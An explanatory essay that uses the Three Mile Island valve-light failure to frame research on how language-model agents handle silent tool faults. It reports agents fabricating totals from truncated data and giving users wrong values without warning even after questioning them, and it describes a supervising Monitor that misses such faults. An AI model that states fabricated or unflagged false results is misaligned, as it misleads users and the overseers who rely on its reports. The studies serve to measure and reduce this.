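People can also mistake an acknowledgement for an effect, and keep doing so for hours despite the evidence in front of them. On March 28, 1979, a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and the reactor's cooling water drained out through it. A light in the control room showed that the valve had received the signal to close, and the operators took this to mean that it had closed. They didn't stop the leak for 2 hours and 22 minutes, and by then the top of the reactor core was above the water.

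### What the light measured

Cooling water in this type of reactor is under such high pressure that it normally doesn't boil. A tank called the pressurizer, which holds water with steam above it, keeps the pressure steady. If the pressure rises too far, a relief valve at the top of the pressurizer opens and lets steam and water escape through a drain pipe. A second valve, the block valve, sits just before the relief valve, and operators can close it from the control room if the relief valve sticks open.

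Just after 4:00 a.m., the pumps that supplied water to the plant's steam generators stopped. Without that water, the steam generators carried less heat away from the reactor, so the reactor's cooling water heated up and expanded, and the relief valve opened as designed. The reactor shut down automatically within seconds and the pressure fell. Thirteen seconds into the accident, the valve should have closed, but it stayed open even though the electric power that had opened it went off.

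In a July 1979 report, a task force of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) explained why the light was misleading. Its sensor was on the solenoid, the electromagnet that operates the valve, rather than on the valve itself. The light could show that the circuit had failed to send the closing signal, but not that the valve had received the signal and stuck. Even the NRC's public summary of the accident says the instruments indicated that the valve was closed, which the operators had inferred from a light that didn't measure the valve's position.

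The President's Commission that investigated the accident, often called the Kemeny Commission, found that the same valve had stuck open about a year earlier. The control room got its indicator light in response to that incident, but during the accident the light concealed the same failure.

Such failures were rare. From incomplete data, the NRC task force counted five failures to close properly, including this one, in about 230 relief valve openings at reactors of this type, or roughly 2%. The other four had no serious consequences.

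### The other readings

The operators had plenty of other evidence that water was escaping.

| Time | Reading | How the crew understood it |
|---|---|---|
| From the first minute | The pressurizer's water level rose while the pressure fell | The system had too much water |
| First two hours | The drain pipe behind the relief valve was hot, at up to 285°F | An old leak, and heat left over from the valve's normal opening |
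| 4:11 | An alarm for high water in the sump, a drainage pit in the building around the reactor | Water of unknown origin |
| About 4:20 | Instruments counted more neutrons than normal in the core | The crew did not recognise this as a sign of steam in the core |
| Shortly after 5:00 | The pumps circulating the cooling water shook violently | The shaking might damage the pumps or pipes |

The crew's interpretation of the water level did the most harm. About two minutes into the accident, two emergency pumps started automatically and began adding roughly 1,000 gallons of water a minute. The level in the pressurizer kept rising. The operators had learned in training never to let the system fill completely, because its pressure would then be hard to control. About two and a half minutes later, operator Edward Frederick shut down one pump and cut the flow from the other to less than 100 gallons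 a minute.

The level gauge measured the water in the pressurizer, but the crew used it to judge how much water the whole system held. Normally the two rose and fell together. But five and a half minutes into the accident, the water in the reactor began to boil, and the steam pushed water from the reactor into the pressurizer. The level rose because the core was losing water, and the crew responded by draining more.

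This second mistake made the first harder to notice. The operators thought the relief valve was closed, so they saw no obvious leak, and the high level seemed to mean there was plenty of water. That in turn gave them little reason to suspect the valve.

The drain pipe's temperature was the most direct evidence about the valve. One of the plant's emergency procedures treated a temperature of 200°F as a sign that the relief valve was open, and another told operators to close the block valve at 130°F. But a valve had been leaking slightly before the accident, so the pipe was often hot. William Zewe, the shift supervisor, later found a reading of about 198°F in the logs and remembered some just over 200°F. He recalled readings of around 230°F on the morning of the accident, which he attributed to the valve having opened and the pipe needing time to cool.

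The NRC task force agreed that this temperature was ambiguous. A small leak heats the pipe, the pipe cools slowly after a valve opens, and at some plants several valves share a drain, so one open valve can raise the readings for all of them. Zewe's explanation was therefore reasonable at first, but it became less plausible as the pipe stayed hot.

### How the leak stopped

Shortly after 6:00 a.m., several managers discussed the accident by telephone. Leland Rogers, who represented the reactor's manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, asked whether the block valve was shut. The plant's superintendent of technical support didn't know and sent someone to find out. Rogers soon heard that it was shut. The operators closed the valve at 6:22.

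It is unclear whether the crew closed the valve because of Rogers's question. Frederick testified that a supervisor arriving for the next shift had suggested closing it, but also that the crew did it because they could think of nothing else to try. The idea may have come from someone who had not spent the past two hours in the control room, or the crew may have stopped the leak without diagnosing it.

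After the valve was closed, the crew waited almost another hour before turning the emergency pumps back up to replace the lost water. Investigators could not explain the delay. The crew may still have thought, as they had while the valve was open, that the system had enough water.

Two valves on the emergency water lines to the steam generators were also closed that morning when they should have been open. Lights in the control room showed this, but a maintenance tag covered one of them, and an operator overlooked the other for reasons nobody could establish. Eight minutes into the accident, someone realised that no water was getting through. The operator Craig Faust checked the lights, found the two closed valves and opened them. Because these lights were accurate, Faust could find the fault once he checked them, whereas checking the relief valve's light again would only have reinforced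 the mistaken belief that the valve was closed.

### What the regulator changed

The NRC's first response relied on instruments that plants already had. Seventeen days after the accident, its *Bulletin 79-06A* (1979) required plants to write procedures listing the readings that could reveal an open relief valve, such as the temperature of the drain pipe or the pressure in the tank it led to. The procedures also had to direct operators to close the block valve by hand.

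The July report went further and recommended that every control room have a direct indication of whether these valves were open. Plants could either install a reliable valve-position sensor or measure the flow in the pipe downstream of the valve. The NRC (1979) told plant operators in a letter to start on the report's recommendations as soon as possible and to commit to a schedule within 30 days. Federal regulations later required direct indication (NRC, *References and Guidance*).

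EPRI, the electric power industry's research institute, evaluated one way to do this, using sensors that work much like microphones. Engineers attach them to the outside of the valve or a nearby pipe, where escaping steam is far louder than the background noise. Unlike the old light, these sensors respond to the steam itself, so they can detect a leak even if the closing signal went through.

### How belief should change after a reply

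Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra's *Planning and Acting in Partially Observable Stochastic Domains* (1998) sets out how an ideal agent would keep track of a world that it can't observe directly. The agent has a belief state b, which gives a probability b(s) to each state s that the world might be in. After taking an action a and receiving an observation o, the agent calculates a new probability for each possible state s′:

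b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) · Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / Pr(o | a, b)

T(s, a, s′) is the probability that the action takes the world from s to s′, so the sum is the probability the agent assigns to s′ before it receives the observation. O(s′, a, o) is the observation model, the probability of receiving o if the world is now in state s′. The denominator is the overall probability of the observation, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

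Suppose the relief valve is either "closed" or "stuck open". The light looked the same in both states, so O has the same value for both and cancels out. The light should therefore have left the probability of a stuck valve unchanged, at about 2% by the NRC's count. The operators had good reason to expect the valve to close, but they mistakenly treated the light as further evidence that it had, which amounts to using the wrong O.

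The most extreme version of this mistake is to assign zero probability to a tool reporting success when the effect is missing. After one success reply, the agent is certain that the effect is present. Later evidence can't change this, however strong it is, because each update multiplies the probability that the effect is missing, which is now zero, by another number.

Such an agent can still conclude that something went wrong later, because T may allow the world to change again. If it is certain it saved a file but can't find it, it might believe that someone deleted it. This explains the missing file but puts the fault at the wrong step. If nothing the agent considers possible can explain an observation, the denominator is zero and the formula is undefined. The agent then needs a different model of how its tools behave.

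### A worked example

The numbers in this example are purely illustrative. Suppose that a tool produces the intended effect in 95% of calls, fails silently in 3%, and returns an error in 2%. The agent receives a success reply in 98% of calls, so the probability that the effect is missing after such a reply is

0.03 / 0.98 ≈ 3.1%.

This may seem low enough to ignore, but most tasks need more than one call. If an agent makes 20 independent calls, receives 20 success replies and believes all of them, the probability that at least one of its beliefs is false is

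1 − (0.95 / 0.98)²⁰ ≈ 46%.

Now suppose that the agent follows each success reply with a postcondition check. The check catches 90% of missing effects, but it also wrongly flags 2% of real ones. If the check passes, the probability that the effect is missing falls to

(0.03 × 0.10) / (0.03 × 0.10 + 0.95 × 0.98) ≈ 0.3%.

Over 20 calls that all pass, the chance of at least one false belief is about 6%.

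The check also raises false alarms. When it flags a problem, the effect is missing only about 59% of the time, because real effects are far more common than missing ones. An agent that automatically repeated every flagged payment would often pay twice, so it would do better to investigate each flag before acting on it.

Whether a check is worth making depends on how bad a missing effect would be. If there is a 3.1% chance that the effect is missing and the check catches 90% of missing effects, then, ignoring false alarms, the check is worth making when a missed failure would be more than about 36 times as bad as having to make the check. An agent that puts the chance at zero will never find a check worth making, so its certainty also keeps it from looking for evidence that it is wrong.

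The 46% and 6% figures hold only if the calls are independent. If one broken tool handles all 20, the failures will tend to occur together. More runs will then be free of false beliefs, but a run that has any may have many.

### Three conditions for self-correction

For an agent to find and correct a false belief by its own reasoning, three things have to happen:

- A later observation depends on the fact in question, so it would probably look different if the effect were missing.
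- The agent treats that observation as an anomaly.
- The agent traces the anomaly to the step that went wrong.

Gemini CLI listed the folder it had moved files out of, and that listing did not meet the first condition. The evidence available to the control room met it, because the hot pipe, the water in the sump and the shaking pumps all depended on the open valve or the water escaping through it.

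The crew did treat some of these readings as anomalies. Frederick didn't know where the water in the sump was coming from and thought it might be radioactive, so he recommended shutting off the sump pumps. George Kunder, the superintendent of technical support, arrived at about 4:45 and thought the situation was very unusual because he had never seen such a high pressurizer level together with low pressure. But neither man traced what he saw to the relief valve.

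The crew therefore failed mainly at tracing, partly because they didn't recognize one anomaly. The drain pipe's temperature pointed most directly to the valve, but Zewe thought he could explain it. The readings that puzzled the crew had more possible causes.

The crew also explained the readings one at a time, which may have mattered. Suppose, again for illustration, that the odds start at 45 to 1 against a stuck valve, which matches the NRC's five failures in 230 openings, and that each of three independent readings is five times as likely with the valve stuck open as with it closed. One reading raises the probability of a stuck valve to 10%, so it is still reasonable to think the valve is closed. Two raise it to about 36%, and three to about 74%. A crew that starts again from 2% with every reading will get 10% each time and never reach the right conclusion. The real readings were not fully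 independent, so together they would have been somewhat weaker evidence than this.

The crew could also have closed the block valve without being sure that the relief valve was open. The NRC task force noted that the reactor's required protection against high pressure did not depend on the relief valve, so operators could isolate it. When a precaution takes little effort and is easy to undo, an agent doesn't need to trace the fault first.

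### Why people trust an indicator too much

*Humans and Automation* (Parasuraman and Riley, 1997) defines "misuse" as relying on automation too much, which can lead people to monitor it poorly, and "disuse" as neglecting it, often because it has given too many false alarms. The operators at Three Mile Island did something like both. They relied on a light that had probably matched the valve's position almost every time, and they discounted a temperature reading that had often been high before.

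Parasuraman and Riley also discuss experiments in which people missed more failures of an automated system when they were also doing other work. At Three Mile Island, about 100 alarms went off within minutes, and Faust later testified that he would have liked to throw away the alarm panel because it was giving the crew no useful information.

Over-trust in the light is only part of the explanation. The President's Commission found that the light contributed to the confusion, but also that the operators had never been specifically trained on the dangers of water boiling in the core. With that training, they might have recognised the falling pressure as a sign of a leak even while they trusted the light.

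### What this means for a language model

The belief-update formula is a standard for comparison that shows how much doubt should remain after a success reply and how much later evidence should add to that doubt. It doesn't describe how a language model reaches its next decision. The model doesn't compute the update, at least not as an explicit step in the agent's loop.

The success message stays in the model's context as a premise. If a hotel's booking tool replies "cancelled" and there is a 3.1% chance that the reply is wrong, the context won't include that chance unless the model or the surrounding program adds it.

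Even so, the model can revise its belief more easily than the agent with a zero in its formula, because the original reply is still in the context. If the hotel later sends a reminder about the stay, the model can reread the reply and question it. That becomes harder if the surrounding program shortens a long context by replacing earlier steps with a summary, which may keep the statement that the booking was cancelled but leave out that this rested on a single reply from the tool.

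## Do agents notice? An experiment with signalled and silent faults

The crew at Three Mile Island noticed several odd readings but didn't trace them to the valve. Kraishan tested whether language-model agents get as far as noticing, by making tools fail on purpose and recording what the agents said and did next. Agents treated the reply as a problem in 91.3% of runs where the tool returned an error, 58.8% of runs where it returned a plausible wrong value, and 26.8% of runs where the call had succeeded. The wrong values hardly changed how often agents left their environment in the expected state. Taking a tool away did change this, although the agents almost always noticed it was missing.

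### How the tools failed

Kraishan drew 24 multi-turn tasks from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a public benchmark for models that call tools. In each task, a user makes several requests in a row (the median is five), and the agent carries them out in a simulated environment such as a file system, travel-booking service or trading account. The environments are programs that keep a state, so an experimenter can inspect what the agent actually changed.

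The six models were three pairs, one each from the Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek and Qwen3 families. Each pair had a reasoning version, which generates reasoning before it acts, and an ordinary version. Every model attempted every task twice under each of five conditions, for 240 runs per model. The Claude pair then repeated all its runs with an extra line in the prompt, bringing the total to 1,920.

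One condition had no fault. In the others, a call timed out, a tool disappeared, a tool rejected a parameter as if someone had renamed it, or a call succeeded but returned a corrupted value. To corrupt a value, the program changed a number by 20 to 60%, dropped an item from a list or replaced a field, while keeping the reply's usual format. Each fault occurred once, usually early in the run. Kraishan excluded 226 runs in which the fault never occurred, mostly because the agent never called the tool that was due to fail.

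### Scoring noticing, replanning and recovery

A second model judged noticing from the agent's next words. To check this judge, Kraishan labelled 100 runs by hand. On the 92 that both had labelled, they agreed 85.9% of the time, which gives a Cohen's kappa of 0.69. Kappa corrects for agreement by luck:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ the agreement expected by chance. Here pₑ works out at about 55%, so the judge closed roughly two thirds of the distance between chance and perfect agreement. That is good enough to detect a gap of 30 points, though not one of three or four.

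Kraishan first wanted a separate category for agents that spot an anomaly and explain it away, as the shift supervisor at Three Mile Island did with the hot drain pipe. Agreement on that three-way scheme was low, with a kappa of only 0.47, so the published results don't report these agents separately. Kaynar and colleagues had similar trouble with two model judges, whose kappa was 0.58 when they sorted agents' behaviour into types and 0.91 when they only had to compare the final answer with the correct one.

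The coding has two other weaknesses. First, an agent that noticed something but didn't mention it counts as not noticing. Second, the judge wasn't told which runs had a fault, but it could read the tool's reply, and an error message reveals the fault. This is less of a problem for the comparison between corrupted and correct values, because those replies look alike.

Replanning was simpler to score. An agent counted as replanning if its first action after the fault used a different tool or different arguments from the failed call.

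For recovery, Kraishan compared the environment's final state Sₐ with the final state Sᵣ of a fault-free run by the same model on the same task:

A(Sₐ, Sᵣ) = (number of fields in Sᵣ that have the same value in Sₐ) / (number of fields in Sᵣ).

A run counted as recovered only if A = 1. The reference was the model's own fault-free run, so a model wasn't marked down for a task it could never do. But the models' choices vary from run to run, and two fault-free runs ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. A fault that did no harm would therefore be expected to give a recovery rate near 63%.

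### What the agents noticed

| Condition | What the agent received | Treated as a problem | Same end state as a fault-free run |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | A correct result | 26.8% | 63.3% |
| Timeout | An error | 91.6% | 59.6% |
| Missing tool | An error | 91.2% | 39.9% |
| Renamed parameter | An error | 91.2% | 59.2% |
| Corrupted value | A plausible wrong result | 58.8% | 60.4% |

Agents noticed the three kinds of error at almost identical rates, even though the errors call for different responses. Timeouts and corrupted values make the fairest comparison because both typically occurred at the second step, and the gap between them is 33 points.

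Read alone, 58.8% suggests that agents catch most wrong values. But the agents also found fault with more than a quarter of the calls that had worked, so some of the complaints about corrupted values would probably have come anyway. Suppose that an agent really notices a corrupted value with probability p, and otherwise complains at the background rate. Then

p + (1 − p) × 0.268 = 0.588,

which gives p ≈ 44%. The same calculation for errors gives about 88%. This is only a rough correction. It assumes that the background complaints have nothing to do with the fault, and Kraishan measured them at the midpoint of fault-free runs, whereas most corrupted values came earlier. The 95% interval around 58.8% is also wide, from 45.7% to 71.2%, because there were only 24 tasks.

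It's also unclear how many of the missed values an agent could have caught. Some corrupted values contradicted information the agent could see, such as a fuel level above the tank's capacity or a list that was shorter than it had been a moment before. But an agent reading an account balance for the first time may have seen nothing to suggest that it is 30% too high. The experiment counts both cases as misses, so the 58.8% figure reflects the evidence available to the agents as well as their attention to it.

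### Why the end state hardly changed

Of the runs in which the agent read a corrupted value, 60.4% ended in the same state as the fault-free run, which is within the normal variation between runs. The fault altered only what the agent read, so the environment stayed correct.

The result is less reassuring than it looks because the score compares states and ignores what the agent told the user. If a user asks for a balance and the agent passes on a wrong one, the run can still count as recovered. The experiment also doesn't include writes that a tool acknowledges but never applies. An agent that believed such a reply would leave the environment in the wrong state. The 60.4% is therefore not an estimate of how well agents would handle a tool that reports cancelling a hotel booking but leaves it in place.

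A missing tool lowered recovery to 39.9%, even though agents noticed it 91.2% of the time. Knowing that a tool is gone doesn't replace it. (The size of the drop is somewhat uncertain, because the figure covers only runs in which the agent tried to use the missing tool, and the baseline covers all fault-free runs.)

Across all the faults, agents recovered in 55.6% of runs where they noticed the fault and 55.7% of runs where they didn't. Pooling the faults hides any benefit of noticing, because corrupted values were the hardest fault to notice and among the easiest to recover from. Among runs with the same type of fault, the odds of recovery were about 1.5 times as high when the agent noticed. Once Kraishan also allowed for differences between models, the ratio fell to 1.29, which could be due to chance.

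The reasoning versions replanned (changed their next action) 10.4 points more often than their ordinary counterparts, but they noticed faults 9.3 points less often and recovered about as often. Three pairs of models are too few to settle whether deliberation helps, and other experiments have produced conflicting results.

### A broken calculator and a simulated household

An agent may use a value from a tool that it would have rejected if asked whether the value was right. An early experiment in *Tools Fail* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2024) shows how much difference asking can make. The researchers gave five models 300 arithmetic problems, such as 9 × (20 + 7), each with an incorrect calculator output that had one digit changed, digits added or removed, or the sign flipped.

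With the simplest prompt, GPT-3.5 answered 23% of the sums correctly and GPT-4 answered 76% correctly. Models often copied the calculator's number and made up a justification for it, and some did far worse than they had without a calculator.

Sun and colleagues then mixed in 300 correct outputs and asked the models only to accept or reject each one. GPT-3.5 judged 79% correctly and GPT-4 92%, where guessing would give 50%. The two tasks aren't equally hard, since rejecting a wrong number doesn't require finding the right one. Still, GPT-3.5 could often tell that an output was wrong, but usually failed to reach the right answer when it was given such an output while solving a sum. An agent in the middle of a task is in the same position, and also has a plan to distract it. Kraishan suggests this is why an extra line in the Claude pair's prompt, telling them to check every result, made no measurable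 difference.

The models' rejections of wrong outputs followed the number of changed characters much more closely than the size of the numerical error. For example, changing 123 to −123 is a large numerical error but adds only one character, while changing it to 119 is an error of only 4 but alters two digits. The models rejected far fewer wrong outputs when the correct answer was above a million. They also caught more errors in sums they could do themselves, although the larger models caught most errors even in sums they had got wrong.

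Sun and colleagues also tested errors that nobody had planted. In ALFRED, a benchmark of household chores in simulated rooms, one tool identifies the objects in a camera image and another plans the agent's next movement. If the first mistakes a tomato for an apple, the second will plan around the wrong object. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro were shown the image and the task and decided whether to accept a tool's output. Their decisions were given F1 scores, which run from 0 to 100 and penalise both misses and false alarms. With a plain prompt, GPT-4o scored 43 on planned movements and 68 on identified objects, while Gemini scored 49 and 60. The best prompts brought all four scores to between 60 and 69. The samples were small, at 490 movements and 214 images, and the models judged only single steps from recorded runs. Still, the results suggest that even a model told to look for errors can miss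 many when it has to compare a tool's output with a picture.

### Wrong values that should be obvious

*When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) introduced ToolMaze, a benchmark that addresses the doubt about whether agents could have noticed the failures. Its 400 tasks chain simulated tools, for instance to look up a share price, convert it to euros and email the result. A tool in the chain returns an error or corrupted data, either once or every time it is called.

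A language model wrote the corrupted replies, under instructions to make the errors detectable by common sense or basic logic, without checking an outside source. Typical examples are a city temperature of −50°C, a stated total of ten items when only two are listed, and a confirmed booking with no booking number.

To count as recovered, an agent had to retry successfully, reach the goal with other tools, or stop and report the problem if there was no other way. These are the average recovery rates of nine models whose prompt warned them that tools might fail:

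| | Fails once | Fails every time |
|---|---|---|
| Error | 81% | 38% |
| Corrupted data | 28% | 18% |

When a tool fails once, calling it again fixes the problem whether the failure was an error or corrupted data. But agents recovered 54 points less often from corrupted data, which came with no error. Persistent errors were also hard to handle, which matches Kraishan's result for missing tools. Agents did only about ten points better on signalled permanent failures than on silent temporary ones.

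Silent faults did even more damage without the warning in the prompt. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 77% of tasks when all the tools worked, 49% when one tool returned a single error, and 6% when one tool returned corrupted data once. This is compatible with Kraishan's finding that corruption had almost no effect on end states. In ToolMaze, later tools needed the corrupted fields, so an agent that accepted them carried the mistake into its next actions. In Kraishan's tasks, the agent may often not have needed the corrupted value.

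ToolMaze doesn't separately score whether agents notice a fault. Zhu, Ma and colleagues attribute the gap to agents trusting corrupted data too much, and this probably explains most of it. But in one of their examples, the agent recognised that the data were corrupted and still called the next tool, so some failures happened after the agent had noticed.

### Do stronger models close the gap?

On ToolMaze, stronger models cope better with silent faults, but they still recover from them much less often than from signalled ones. With the warning in the prompt, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each recovered from about 90% of one-time errors, but from 29%, 30% and 55% of one-time corruptions, respectively.

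Across the six open-weight models in the benchmark, a tenfold increase in parameters was associated with a success rate 17.9 points higher when the tools worked and a recovery rate 4.9 points higher when they didn't. Zhu, Ma and colleagues conclude that fault tolerance improves 3.66 times more slowly than ordinary performance. That ratio is fragile because it is based on only six models, which come from several developers, and because the recovery rate averages signalled and silent faults together.

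In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) tested 14 recent models with a modern version of the broken calculator, a code executor that printed wrong numbers. GPT-5.4 nano could solve 93.6% of the problems without any tool, but it gave the executor's wrong number in 60.4% of cases. Gemini 3.7 Flash, about as good at the arithmetic, did so in 8.3%. Evidently, a model may accept a tool's wrong answer even when it can work out the right one itself. Larger models generally adopted fewer wrong values, though not with every tool.

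They also gave four frontier models, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6, web searches with falsified results. All four repeated the false answer about half the time. Some of this is reasonable, because the false answers were plausible, such as the name of a former German chancellor, and search results should reflect changes more recent than a model's training data. But the models also abandoned 33% to 40% of the answers they had got right without searching. In the traces that Yang and colleagues could read, agents sometimes questioned a tool's result or stated the correct value, but then gave the user the wrong one without a warning, so better fault detection would not have helped those users.

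There is also some evidence that stronger models defer more to their tools. In *When the Tool Decides*, Wang and Vemuri (2026) gave agents built on open-weight models a graph neural network, which classifies items by their links to other items. Stronger models adopted the network's output more completely, even where they had better alternatives of their own.

Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026), in *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, found something similar in three versions of GPT-5.6. The agents had to count the catalogue records that met two or three conditions. The catalogue mishandled the request, for example by ignoring one of the conditions, and returned a wrong count with a success code. Sol, the version that made the fewest mistakes when the catalogue worked, reported a wrong count in 89.4% of the faulty runs, compared with 62.3% for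 Terra and 59.0% for Luna. The logs of these runs aren't public, so the reason is unknown.

The catalogue returned only a number, so the agents could not have found the fault by reading the reply more carefully. They would have had to send extra queries, for instance to check that the number of records meeting a condition and the number failing it added up to the total. The test therefore measures whether an agent looks for evidence of a fault when it has no reason to suspect one. Sol did not, despite its ability on ordinary tasks.

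Ability helped more in a test on nine public research databases, where the agents worked from documentation that gave one search filter the wrong name. Seven open-weight models reported wrong counts in 89.8% of runs on average, but Sol and Terra did so in 48.9%. Sol and Terra may have known the correct filter names from training, which would have let them avoid the fault without noticing it.

In the catalogue test, Dip and colleagues also had the surrounding program run the extra queries and warn the agent when the numbers were inconsistent, which turned the silent fault into a signalled one. Sol's wrong answers fell from 89.4% to 11.3%. Terra's fell only to 53.9%, and Luna's rose slightly, to 63.2%. Sol, the strongest of the three, was therefore the worst at handling the fault unaided but the best at using a warning. However, the set-up also lowered Sol's accuracy on tasks where the catalogue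 worked correctly, from 98.6% to 77.8%.

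## Truncated results taken as complete: the RetryRealistic experiment

A truncated result is missing rows but may contain no wrong values for an agent to question. Kaynar and colleagues compared this fault with eight others in a testbed called RetryRealistic. Agents stated a false answer as fact in 38.3% of runs when a tool returned partial data. When a tool denied permission, they rarely found the right answer but usually admitted that they hadn't.

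### The testbed

RetryRealistic uses real files whose permissions the operating system enforces, real databases, a restricted command line, and a local web server with fixed responses. The agents ran on Claude Haiku, two Llama models and a DeepSeek model, the only one of the four built for reasoning. They had eight tools and 30 multi-step tasks. Kaynar and colleagues injected nine types of fault, including denied permissions, missing logins, network errors, malformed output and partial data, and controlled how long each fault lasted.

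The RetryRealistic experiment compared the final answers of 2,100 faulted runs with the ground truth and graded each run as correct, fabricated or an honest failure. Overall, 45.6% of runs were correct, 17.3% were fabricated and 37.1% were honest failures. Across models, the share of correct runs ranged from 19% to 68%, and the share of fabricated runs from 6% to 26%.

In the revenue example from the first section, the agent received half the rows, added them up correctly and reported 32,000 dollars instead of 48,750. Even if it had known that half the rows were missing, it couldn't have corrected the total by doubling it. The rows it received held about two thirds of the revenue, so doubling would have overstated the total at 64,000 dollars, an error almost as large. The agent needed to get the other rows or say that the total was incomplete. It could have discovered the problem by comparing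 the number of rows it received with the number at the source.

Tool results also get cut short when nobody is injecting faults. *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window* (2026) describes a deployed agent whose surrounding program cut tool results at 6,000 characters. Over 720 runs, the program cut 3,827 of 11,189 results. One field in the cut results reached the model in 4.7% of calls, while another reached it in 99.3%. Those cuts broke the results' format, which at least gives a model a clue that something is missing, whereas the partial data in RetryRealistic arrived without any error.

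### What each fault cost

When a tool reported that permission was denied, agents answered correctly in 6.6% of runs, failed honestly in 78.1%, and fabricated an answer in the other 15% or so. Partial data, a silent fault, led to far more false answers but also more correct ones. In a follow-up test with the same kind of fault, agents got 42.0% right. For many users, a false answer is worse than an honest failure, because someone who learns that a file is unreadable can fix its permissions, but someone who receives a false total of 32,000 dollars may put it in a budget.

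Agents gave so few correct answers after the denied permission because they couldn't get round it, not because the tool reported it. On a real operating system, an agent can sometimes change a file's permissions itself, but Kaynar and colleagues had blocked this. When they lifted the block, DeepSeek's correct answers rose from 9.7% to 81.9%, while those of the smaller Llama model rose only from 0% to 4.2%. DeepSeek could see from the error message what to repair. Outside a test, someone may have restricted the file on purpose, so an agent should ask before changing its permissions. Signalled faults don't generally lead to fewer correct answers than silent ones. In ToolMaze, the benchmark by Zhu and colleagues, agents recovered less often from corrupted data than from errors.

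### Silent ingestion

Kaynar and colleagues found that agents fabricated less often in runs where they retried a failing call more times. Agents fabricated in 20.7% of runs with at most one retry, compared with 7.0% of runs with three or more, and in the latter group they failed honestly in 82.2% of runs. When faults returned partial data, agents repeated the faulted call in only 55 of 609 runs. They mostly took the faulty data at face value and built an answer on them, which is the silent ingestion mentioned in the first section.

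The retry counts alone are weak evidence because agents mostly retry when they see an error. Runs with many retries therefore probably had signalled faults, and those runs may differ in other ways. Too few agents repeated a call that had returned partial data to tell whether repeating it would have helped.

In a further experiment, Kaynar and colleagues avoided the first problem by changing only the content of the reply and keeping the tool, the timing of the fault and its persistence the same. They ran each of 27 tasks three times with each of four models, for a total of 324 runs with each kind of reply.

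| Reply | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data | 42.0% | 35.2% | 22.8% |
| Valid but empty result | 55.6% | 19.8% | 24.7% |
| Denial | 60.5% | 16.0% | 23.5% |

The share of honest failures hardly changed. Replacing partial data with a denial mostly turned false answers into correct ones, presumably because agents that received a denial went looking for the data and could often still get it. This is the best evidence for silent ingestion, since the conditions differed only in whether the agent received something it could mistake for a full result.

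Silent ingestion can't explain all of the fabrication, though. Agents also fabricated in 16.0% of runs after a plain denial, so the partial data account for about 19 more percentage points. DeepSeek fabricated in 25% of runs with partial data and in none after a denial. Llama-3.1-8B, the smaller Llama model, fabricated in 37% of runs with partial data and 33% after a denial, so it would probably have given many of its false answers whatever the tool had returned.

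Truncation is much less harmful when it removes the only value the agent needs. In the experiment by Sethi and colleagues, truncated replies led to dishonest answers in only 3.5% of cases under the main prompt, because the requested value was visibly missing. When half of a revenue table is cut off, an agent can still calculate a total from the remaining rows.

### The Monitor and its limit

Kaynar and colleagues also built a Monitor to supervise the agents. After the first error in a run, a language model reviews each later step, with access to the task, the record of the run and simple counts such as the number of consecutive errors. It can send the agent up to five instructions per run, for example to stop repeating a call that will never succeed.

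The Monitor also runs four checks on the agent's final answer. The first three are ordinary code and can catch a value that appears in none of the tool outputs, or a total that doesn't match a fresh calculation from the rows the agent retrieved. In the fourth, a language model decides whether the agent has answered a materially different question from the one it was given. If an answer fails a check, the Monitor sends it back with an instruction and the agent may revise it once, so a correct answer can still stand if a check fails it by mistake.

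| | No Monitor | Without the drift check | Full Monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all faults | 45.6% | 54.7% | 56.3% |
| Fabricated, all faults | 17.3% | 13.4% | 10.8% |
| Honest failure, all faults | 37.1% | 31.9% | 33.0% |
| Fabricated, partial data | 38.3% | 40.7% | 32.1% |

Across all faults, the Monitor cut fabrication by more than a third and raised the share of correct answers. With partial data, the improvement was small enough that some of it may be chance. The Monitor activates only after an error, and a truncated result doesn't produce one. It never acted in 224 of the 324 runs with partial data.

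Starting earlier would not have been enough. If the Monitor had checked the revenue total, it would have added up the rows the agent had received and also got 32,000. In the notation from the first section, the check compares the agent's answer with the reply r, but the fault is a mismatch between r and the state of the world S, so a correct calculation from incomplete rows passes.

The Monitor helped the weaker agents most. One Llama model went from 19% to 39% correct and the other from 33% to 55%, while DeepSeek rose from 67.6% to 73.9%. Claude Haiku's rate of correct answers fell by 5.7 points, and its fabrication rate fell by 6.9 points. Since the Monitor runs on a strong proprietary model, the Llama agents may have gained partly from its advice about what to try next. The recalculation check also rejected some correct answers that required a further step, such as converting a total,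 so a repaired version might do better.

A more capable checker can't catch this kind of failure if it sees only what the agent saw. Jeffries (2026), in *Who Verifies the Tools?*, studied a research assistant for a historical archive in New York. Its search tool returned at most 20 documents and reported "Found 20 document(s)", even when 4,772 matched. Jeffries wrote false answers, such as a claim that the archive held exactly 20 matching documents, and had three models judge whether the tool's output supported them. The test covered three kinds of omission, including this one, and the models accepted the false answers in all 90 judgments. When the tool's output included the missing facts, the models rejected the false answers in all 90.

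An answer can be false and still be supported by the tool's output, so Jeffries used 46 false answers written by agents to test whether the checkers had been asked the wrong question. Asking whether an answer was "correct" instead of "supported" made no real difference, with acceptance at 98% and 96%. Supplying the missing facts but keeping the original question lowered acceptance to 61%. Supplying the facts and asking whether the answer was correct lowered it to zero.

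On questions about capped results, the agents overclaimed in 62% of answers with the original wording and in none when the tool gave the full count and labeled the list as partial. The new wording also included instructions on how to treat the results, so the count may not explain all of the improvement.

For the revenue task, the equivalent would be for the Monitor to count the source rows itself before accepting a total, even if no error has appeared. Dip and colleagues' extra catalogue queries worked on the same principle.

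### Does deliberation help?

In the main experiment, agents wrote out their reasoning before acting. When Kaynar and colleagues removed this step, the rate of correct answers barely changed, at 45.5%, but fabrication rose by 8.3 points to 25.6%. Honest failures, in which agents admitted they hadn't found the answer, must therefore have fallen from 37.1% to about 29%.

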